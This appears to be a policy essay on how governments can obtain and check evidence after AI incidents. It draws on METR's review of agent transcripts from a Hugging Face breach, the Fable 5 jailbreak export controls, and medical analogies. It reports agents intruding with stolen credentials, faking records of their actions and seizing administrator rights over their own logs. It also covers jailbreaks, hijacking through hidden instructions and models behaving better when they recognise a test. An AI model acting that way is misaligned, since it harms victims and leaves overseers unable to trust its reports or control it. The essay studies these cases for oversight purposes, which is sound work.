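The return visits greatly improved the investigation. At first the team worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. To test whether this set was complete, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It estimated that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 in free computing credits to analyse the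 material with AI agents.

METR could not run the main model, though. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not replay the attack with one condition changed. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and everything after 13 July, including the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

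OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. OpenAI also withheld some context on how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

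Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI for the logs on 10 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released them and that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute. He was still asking how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, what had happened to the stolen credentials, and whether OpenAI had shared information about the incident with any government agency. A letter from one member of Congress has no legal force, so OpenAI could choose how much to answer. A week later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked when the company's safety committee had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in the work with independent auditors.

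### What governments can demand

The US government mostly gets access by agreement. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions with weakened safeguards. But companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time, and the centre has no power to subpoena records or block a release.

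The agreements also concern models that companies plan to release, so the centre might never receive a research model that a company intends to keep internal. Testing a model does not give officials access to its logs months later.

In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government had other ways to pressure companies. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies under such pressure may find it hard to refuse a request for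 access. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework covers incidents, because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Britain's AISI has also relied on agreements with developers. In the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, several companies promised to consider outside evaluations. The time allowed for testing can be short. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

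A government that runs a model on its own equipment has the advantage of keeping its own logs. On 4 August AISI revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during its hacking tests, both involving real accounts or services outside the test. Representative Casar's office cited the case in its first letter to OpenAI. AISI did not need OpenAI's permission to check its records, but the episode also shows that a government tester can become the source of an incident.

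The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the three. Under the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If this material is not enough to judge whether the provider has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand the source code and access to the model through the provider's interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses, or supplies misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

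The Commission has been able to enforce these powers only since 2 August 2026, and they might not have applied to the main model in the Hugging Face breach anyway, because of the Act's research exemption. They also don't explicitly include a right to interview engineers, although the Commission's experts can send the company written questions.

### Compulsion or agreement

Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities need compulsory investigative powers because it is hard to know in advance what to ask for. A reporting form can list the date and type of an incident, but officials often discover what else they need only after a serious event. They add that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most also attract the most scrutiny, which gives their competitors a reason to keep quiet. MacKenzie, in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*,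 describes a coalition that wanted the federal government to open its own investigation of the breach, with support from independent auditors.

Investigators who need a company's invitation also have to consider whether they will be invited back. METR acknowledged that a report on a serious incident might discourage developers from calling in outsiders again, and that this concern had affected its judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about the company's reaction.

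The case for a voluntary route comes from Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, who wrote in May about testing before release. Their argument has four premises:

1. The president probably lacks the power to make companies submit models. The closest candidate is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government give priority to defence contracts, support the production of critical goods and gather information from industry. Compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly under any of these headings.
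2. The leading developers already give CAISSI their models for testing.
3. They have good reasons to allow two or three weeks for it. A wave of cyberattacks traced to an untested model would ruin a company's reputation, and a working voluntary system could help to keep a mandatory one away.
4. The government can already act on the results. CAISSI can warn CISA, the cybersecurity agency, whose director can draw on an emergency fund to help likely victims if a significant incident is about to happen.

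If all four premises hold, the government can protect the country without a new law. The legal premise looked weaker in June than in May, because the Commerce Department had found a tool in export controls that was not on Ball and Frazier's list. Even if they are right about the president's existing powers, Congress could create new ones.

The argument is weakest after an incident, when it matters most. Before release, a developer wants to sell its model, and two weeks of testing is a small burden. After an incident, it has less to gain from opening its files and may be handing evidence to people who plan to sue it. OpenAI did invite outsiders in, which counts against the most cynical prediction, but it helped choose the questions and the dates, whereas officials with a legal power could have asked about 14 July.

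Ball and Frazier mention a power that may be better suited to incidents than to testing. The Defense Production Act lets the government inspect companies' "books, records and properties", normally to find weak points in supply chains. Demanding an AI agent's logs would be closer to such an inspection than demanding a model would be, though a court might still object to the purpose.

Companies object to wider access mainly because of security and staff time. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or carry know-how from one developer to another, and supervising visitors takes engineers away from fixing the fault. Charnock and colleagues think methods from other industries can manage most of these problems, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms on company premises and a single liaison officer.

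A harder objection is that compelling a company may produce less information than relying on its goodwill. OpenAI brought METR back twice, raised METR's limits on computing use tenfold and let it talk to busy researchers. A company under orders may supply only what the order specifies, and investigators can't order a dataset they don't know exists. A legal power therefore seems most useful in reserve. Officials would ask first, on terms agreed before any incident, and compel only if the company refuses or its answers are inconsistent. The threat of compulsion would also make the company more likely to agree to the initial request.

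### How OpenSAFELY gave researchers access to patient records

During the pandemic, researchers in England solved a related problem with OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing medical records without handing them over. In March 2020 the government needed to know who was most likely to die of COVID-19. General practitioners' records contained much of the information needed, but also highly private details about millions of people. Removing names would not have protected their privacy, since someone could still identify a celebrity's record from a few publicly known facts.

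OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse records without seeing them. A researcher writes a program using dummy records, which have the same structure as the real ones but don't describe real people. The system runs the finished program in the data centre that holds the real records and produces tables and graphs. The researcher sees only these results, inside a secure viewing area. Before any result leaves that area, at least two trained people check that it does not reveal anything about an individual. OpenSAFELY reports that its checkers deal with most requests in fewer than seven days.

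The system logs every run, and researchers must publish their code. Since late 2020 a public website has listed the runs, partly because privacy campaigners asked for it. The British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and the campaign group medConfidential, which had objected to earlier national schemes, wrote to the health secretary in support.

The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group that led the work, says it took 42 days to get the system running, while the University of Oxford counts five weeks from the start of the project to the first analysis. Besides good software, the speed depended on a government legal notice that allowed the use of health records for the pandemic, and on TPP, a company that stores records for GPs, agreeing to take part as soon as the researchers asked.

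The first results appeared on 7 May 2020 as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. In *OpenSAFELY*, Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020) linked the records of 17,278,392 adults to 10,926 deaths from COVID-19. After adjusting for other factors, they found that people aged 80 or over had about 20 times the risk of those in their fifties, and that men had 1.59 times the risk of women. Black people had 1.48 times the risk of white people, and South Asian people 1.45 times. Existing illness and deprivation explained only a small part of the difference between ethnic groups. Only two of the authors ran code on the system, and no individual record left TPP's servers.

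The researchers could also follow up on odd results. Smokers at first appeared to have a slightly lower risk of death than non-smokers, which might have suggested that nicotine protected them. The team reran the analysis with different adjustments and found that the effect came largely from adjusting for lung disease, which smoking itself can cause. Investigators of an AI incident would need the same freedom to run further analyses after seeing the first results.

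Still, by 7 May Britain had been in lockdown for more than six weeks. OpenSAFELY confirmed that many of the people the government had told to stay at home were at higher risk, but it came too late to inform the original list. By December the system was already in place, so within ten days of the first injection it produced the first figures on which groups were missing out on vaccines.

### A version for company logs

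Suppose such a system already existed when the pump agent got loose, and an official wanted to know how many water companies had the same problem. Without seeing any customer's data, an analyst could send the developer a program that counts, for each company, the sessions in which the agent used a password nobody had issued to it. The program might find such sessions at four of 31 companies. Officials would know whom to warn that afternoon, and the developer would not have disclosed its customers' passwords or its trade secrets.

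Building this would take at least five things:

- **Legal authority prepared in advance,** as the health notice was for patient data, so that lawyers don't spend the first week deciding whether the developer may share its customers' logs.
- **A common format for logs,** with realistic dummy logs on which analysts can test their programs beforehand.
- **Computing power inside the developer's data centre.** A GP's diagnosis is often a short code that a program can count, but an agent's transcript can run to millions of words of free text, and METR had to use AI agents to read it. Those agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time.
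- **Independent people to check what comes out.** They would look for passwords, working attack methods and personal data. OpenSAFELY's usual turnaround of up to a week would be too slow, so some would have to be on call.
- **A record of every query,** open to the public at once or, where it might alert an attacker, after a delay.

The US key practices for control incidents already cover the retention of logs, without which there would be nothing to query.

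The comparison with OpenSAFELY fails because the data holders have different interests. TPP stored patient records for GPs, and NHS England controlled their use for research. TPP had no stake in whether diabetes raised the risk of death. An AI developer holds records that might show its own negligence, and it knows far better than the analyst what they should contain. A program sent to the developer's data centre can search only the files the developer has loaded. If the log for 27 June is missing, the program will return an answer that looks complete but is wrong.

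The agents themselves may also make the logs unreliable. More than 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed contained faked records of the agents' actions. The fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But by 19 July the agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held their messages, and OpenAI did not copy those messages until the following day. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

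A version for companies under suspicion would therefore need an outsider to take charge of the evidence early. The developer could deposit a copy of its logs with an independent custodian as soon as it sends a notice. If it can't move that much data, it could send a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files. The code would no longer match if anyone changed the files, but it couldn't prove that they were complete or accurate to begin with. To check this, investigators could compare the files with records the developer doesn't control, such as the victim's own logs or those of a cloud provider. Hugging Face's records, for example, supported METR's finding that the agents lost access on 13 July.

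Researchers can lose access to data even when the company holding it has cooperated. Since January 2026 they have been unable to use OpenSAFELY on the records held by Optum, the other large supplier of GP systems, because Optum and NHS England had not agreed on funding. A government that wanted emergency access to AI logs would have to settle who pays for it and maintain the funding in years without an incident.

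### Staff and outside evaluators

Staff can tell investigators that a log is missing, but only if they feel safe doing so. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact.

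Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI insisted the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR.

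The three dispute this, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

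In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model, or communicating improperly with METR. They feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without the findings of OpenAI's investigation. Companies must protect confidential information, and an employee may break a sensible rule while doing useful safety work. But the next engineer an investigator approaches will know that METR's main contact lost his job and said METR was the reason. That engineer may check every sentence with a lawyer first, and officials would then lose the speed that makes staff such a valuable source.

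Whistleblower laws give some protection to staff who raise concerns. California's SB 53 covers frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for raising a concern if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

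The protection covers disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to a foreign government or an outside evaluator such as METR. If the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for a reportable incident, as Arnold and Llerena suspect, an employee who revealed it might have struggled to show that OpenAI had broken the reporting rules. California's general whistleblower law may help in such cases, since it protects people who report a suspected breach of any state or federal law to the authorities.

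The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office runs a secure channel for reports. The law protects contractors as well as employees, but it gives little protection to an engineer who works for an American company in San Francisco.

Whistleblower laws are designed for employees who bypass their employer to report wrongdoing. Investigators mostly need staff to answer more routine questions, such as which dataset is incomplete or what a column heading means. A developer could name contacts before any incident and give them written permission to answer technical questions from a particular evaluator or agency, with a list of what they must not disclose. If a contact were later accused of disclosing too much, both the contact and the company could refer to that document.

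## Checking a technical claim in hours or days

Officials who have the model, the logs or an engineer on the phone still have to check whether what they have heard is true. Any claim about an AI system raises three separate questions: whether the reported event happened, whether it can be reproduced, and whether it means what the person reporting it claims.

Suppose a security researcher tells the government that the AI agent running a city's water pumps can cut off the city's water. Engineers may find in the logs that the agent changed a pump setting on Tuesday, and they could run the same task fifty more times to see whether that was a fluke. But the pumps may have alarms, manual valves and hard limits on how far a setting can move, so the agent could misbehave in all fifty runs without cutting off anyone's water. An official who hears that engineers have "confirmed" the claim should ask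 whether they confirmed that the agent changed the setting, that it does so repeatedly, or that it can cut off the water.

Engineers can often find out within a day whether something happened and whether it recurs. The decision to switch a system off depends mostly on what it means, which usually takes longer to work out. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic agreed that someone had got past the safeguards on one of the company's models, but disagreed about how much it mattered.

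### The export controls on Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards meant to block that ability. The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering dangerous requests.

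Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

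Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

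Between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and Lutnick's letter, the government had about a day to check Amazon's claim.

### Who had tested what

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, Anthropic said that its own teams, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, as opposed to a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks only one or a few. AISI did get past the safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agent tasks, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which cites Anthropic's documentation.

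Most public information about Amazon's tests comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic privately sent her Amazon's report. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work and that removing it would make the model worse at repairing software. Her account calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, although she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws.

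Moussouris and other security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them, but she thought she was the only outside expert who had read the report. The letter is good evidence of how much defenders valued the models, but officials can't learn anything about the jailbreak from it.

Anthropic ran the most useful test by giving other models the same tasks. On 12 June it said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, had the level of ability shown in the report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that three less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

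These results are strong evidence about the tasks in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the jailbreak. A test that every model passes cannot distinguish strong models from weak ones. To find out whether the jailbreak unlocked the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous, testers would need to check whether it let Fable 5 do tasks that otherwise only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its announcement does not describe such a test.

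CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, was the obvious body to run such a check. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is a company's summary of a government result, and it covers the safeguards as a whole, so it does not settle how serious Amazon's finding was.

It is also unclear whether CAISI examined the jailbreak before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an official assessment of how risky it was to let the model spread (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he replied that this work belonged to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require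 them to.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the administration's account, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the day after the order. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

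Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It had warned at launch that some jailbreaks would get through, because no developer knows how to prevent them all.

The two sides may not have been looking at the same evidence. Amazon had shared a report with officials, but Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Two sides can't settle a technical dispute in 90 minutes when only one has the written report. Anthropic tracked down a report that it believed was the basis of the order and tested its findings. If it was right, the two sides could at least have argued about the same experiment.

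The calls from other companies may have made the claim look better established than it was. Separate tests by six companies would be strong evidence, but if the other five had only heard about Amazon's test, their calls would add no evidence. CNAS says researchers at several companies jailbroke the model, but neither side has published the researchers' results.

Officials may also have had worries that testing the jailbreak could not have resolved. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, after a dispute over which foreign organisations could use Mythos. The news outlet Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

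### What changed by 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which by its own measurements blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. According to DW, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls linked the decision to such commitments. In a public post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude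 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. An outsider can't tell from this whether the new classifier, the promises or a second look at the original finding did most to persuade the government to lift the controls.

Both sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could obtain it. CNAS proposes a similar scale, which also covers whether the technique works only in a single exchange or throughout a long agent task. More importantly, CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process that receives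 reports, reproduces the attack and its variants, tests them on other companies' models, and rates the severity before anyone chooses a response.

With such a scale, Sacks and Amodei would probably still have disagreed, but their disagreement could have been about a particular score, and a test of harder tasks might have changed one of their minds. Whether the government was right to act before anyone had run that test is a separate question from whether the claim was true, because it concerns how to make decisions under uncertainty.

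### Surgisphere

During the pandemic, health authorities made a comparable decision on evidence that turned out to be worthless. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug many hospitals were giving to COVID-19 patients. Mandeep Mehra and colleagues reported on 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. Of those who took hydroxychloroquine alone, 18.0% died in hospital, compared with 9.3% of patients who took none of the drugs studied. After adjustments for age, illness and other factors, the drug still appeared to raise the risk of death by about a third.

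On 25 May WHO announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of Solidarity, its international drug trial. Trials in Britain and France paused too. All the data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that said it collected records from hospitals around the world. Neither the journal's reviewers nor WHO had seen those records.

Outsiders found the problems without access to the full dataset. By 28 May, more than a hundred researchers had signed an open letter about the study. The study counted 73 deaths in Australia by 21 April, when the country had recorded 67. Its figures for Africa implied that hospitals with sophisticated electronic records had treated about a quarter of the continent's known cases. Surgisphere said the Australian figure was wrong because it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong region, but it would not give the full dataset to independent auditors.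 Three of the four authors retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after it appeared. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere data the same day.

The authorities had considered what the study's findings meant without first checking whether the reported events had happened. They could have compared the study's deaths with national totals in an afternoon, and the discrepancy would have justified a call to Surgisphere before WHO stopped recruiting patients. Officials can check claims about AI in the same way. If someone reports 40,000 attacks by a model on a day when its developer served only 10,000 users, officials should first ask how both figures could be true.

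The trials that continued produced better evidence. RECOVERY, a large British trial, was also testing hydroxychloroquine. After the *Lancet* paper appeared, the trial's independent data monitoring committee, which could see who had received the drug, reviewed the results so far and recommended that the trial continue. On 5 June the investigators announced that 25.7% of 1,542 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 on usual care. Chance could explain a difference that small. The drug didn't help, but any harm was far smaller than Surgisphere's data suggested.

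WHO reasonably worried about patients' safety, and it restarted its trial on 3 June. But the deaths already recorded in that trial were a more reliable source than the paper. WHO could have asked the trial's safety committee to review them first, as Britain did.

### RECOVERY and dexamethasone

RECOVERY's best-known result concerned dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. Some doctors expected it to help patients whose immune systems were damaging their lungs, while others feared it would weaken the body's defences against the virus. The investigators drafted the protocol on 10 March 2020, enrolled the first patient nine days later and announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June, 98 days after the first draft.

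The trial compared 2,104 patients who received dexamethasone with 4,321 who did not. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the first group and 25.7% of the second had died. The benefit was much larger among patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it, so treating about eight of them saved one life. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have done slightly worse. The NHS began using the drug for patients on oxygen or ventilators the same day.

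The investigators worked this quickly by asking very little of busy hospitals. At more than 170 hospitals, a doctor or nurse entered a few details on a website, which assigned the patient to a treatment at random, and staff later filled in one short form when the patient died, went home or reached 28 days. The main outcome was death, which is hard to dispute. The regulator and an ethics committee had approved the common design within days in March, and the investigators could add drugs by amending the protocol instead of starting again.

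A hundred days is far too long for most AI incidents, but much of that time was spent waiting for people to fall ill and then waiting 28 days for each outcome. Testers can start a thousand runs of an AI agent in the morning and often have the outcomes by evening. They can prepare as RECOVERY did, with a simple test, an outcome that everyone accepts, and approval before the emergency. In June, Anthropic and the government could have agreed before the launch on a set of tasks that only Mythos 5 could do, and on how many of them a jailbroken Fable 5 would have to complete before the company withdrew it. Amazon's finding would then have led to a test that evening instead of an argument over how to describe the finding.

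### Why a repeated test can give a different answer

Testers who repeat an experiment on an AI model may get a different result even if nobody has made a mistake. A model's answers depend partly on chance, so the same request can succeed once and fail minutes later. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use, the time and computing power it has, and the tester's skill.

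In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, tested whether malicious instructions hidden in an email or file could take over an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. The institute then developed new attacks with British colleagues, which raised the success rate to 81% against the same agent. In another test, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A minister told 11% would reasonably have made a different decision about the agent than one told 81%.

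If an attack works with probability *p* on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works 1% of the time, a hundred tries give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts may still fail against someone who keeps trying, unless the developer notices the early failures and closes the account. Anthropic relies on both this kind of monitoring and its new classifier, and said that the rare answers that get past the classifier may lack the detail an attacker would need.

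Negative results need even more care. If a behaviour never appears in *n* runs, investigators can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. At that confidence level, 30 clean runs rule out rates above about 10%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%. An agent that misbehaves in one run in 200 could pass both tests and still misbehave about five times a day at a company that runs it 1,000 times a day.

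This calculation covers only the conditions the testers tried, so someone with a better method can overturn the result. CNAS gives an example from January 2026, when Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on its defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In February AISI developed a stronger way to search for universal jailbreaks, and in April it found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. This shows how suddenly a report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak can become outdated, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's safeguards would have failed as quickly as OpenAI's.

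Some models can also tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human readers scored 0.92. The models now on sale are much more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

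Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly, and the rate at which it did so in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that such thoughts made it behave better. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. An official who hears that a developer's overnight fix "passed all the tests" should ask whether the model could tell that it was being tested. A test that replays real logs, with their real file names and clutter, is harder for the model to recognise than a tidy invented scenario.

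The product also keeps changing, which makes claims harder to check. Nobody can now repeat Amazon's experiment on the public version of Fable 5 because the new classifier would block it.

### How long evaluations take

The times below come from different kinds of work, so they do not rank the organisations by speed.

| Evaluation | Time |
|---|---|
| AISI finds a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 | 6 hours |
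| AISI gets past Fable 5's safeguards | Hours for single exchanges, days for agent tasks |
| AISI tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release | Less than a week |
| METR studies the agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face breach | 6 days at OpenAI's offices |
| CAISI tests Fable 5's improved safeguards | At most 18 days |
| METR tests OpenAI's o3 before release | About 3 weeks |
| CAISI tests DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, after release | At most 6 weeks |

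Evaluators work fastest when they only have to find one example, since one working jailbreak proves that a model can be jailbroken. It takes days or weeks to measure how often something happens, compare models fairly or judge whether a fix holds, because testers need many runs and have to check that their own tools aren't causing the result. Finding an example can take longer as safeguards improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two models released six months apart, in which its experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological questions. They needed about 10 minutes to find one in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one.

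A government can therefore expect to learn quickly whether a reported problem can happen, but to wait longer to learn whether the system is now safe. It can shorten that wait by keeping accounts, contracts and test tasks ready, since evaluators who start from nothing may spend the first day or two getting their software to work with the developer's model.

### What a claim should arrive with

The person who reports a dangerous behaviour usually already has most of the information a checker needs. Supplying it in a standard format takes the reporter perhaps an hour and can save the checker days. The right-hand column applies the list to Amazon's claim as it stood on 12 June.

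| What to ask for | Why | Fable 5 on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, date and settings | A checker may otherwise test a different product | Known: the public version released three days earlier |
| Complete logs, including failed attempts | They show whether the event happened, and what the reporter left out | Amazon shared a report with officials; Anthropic said the government gave it only verbal evidence |
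| Number of attempts and success rate | One success in three tries and one in 3,000 call for different responses | In neither Anthropic's nor Sacks's account |
| Who has repeated it, and whether they worked independently | Several callers may all be relying on one test | Unclear, despite calls from at least six companies |
| Results from other models on the same tasks | They show what the model adds to the danger | Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could do the same |
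| What harm the reporter thinks could follow, and how | It turns an alarming word into something testers can check | The main point in dispute |
| The reporter's interests | A rival, investor or customer may be right but has a stake | Amazon both invested in Anthropic and sold it computing power |

A reporter who lacks some of these should still call. Hugging Face could not have named the model that attacked it, so a rule against incomplete reports would have excluded the most important report of the summer. Officials can see from the gaps which work they'll have to do themselves.

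An invented case illustrates how far a prepared team could get in three days. At 8 a.m. on Monday, a university laboratory reports that version 4.2 of the pump agent changed settings without permission in 18 of 60 runs on a simulated waterworks. The laboratory sends its logs, test settings and the simulation.

**After 6 hours**, the team has read the logs and confirmed that they come from version 4.2. It has also run the task ten times, and the agent misbehaved in three of those runs, so the behaviour is real and others can reproduce it. Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often it happens, since three out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Officials know enough to warn the water companies, ask the developer to keep its logs, and suggest that operators approve every change by hand. If all ten runs had been clean, the team still could not have dismissed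 the report, because an agent that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs will produce ten clean ones about 6% of the time.

**After 24 hours,** the agent has misbehaved in 54 of 200 runs, or 27%, and the true rate in this simulation is probably between 21% and 34%. The team also ran two other companies' agents 200 times each. One misbehaved twice and the other never did, so the problem is mostly specific to this product. When the team removed a shared folder containing an engineer's password, the agent behaved properly in all 200 runs. The password probably makes the misbehaviour possible, though the team doesn't yet know why the agent looks for it. A minister could now reasonably order this agent's access to pump controls cut off and leave the other two products alone.

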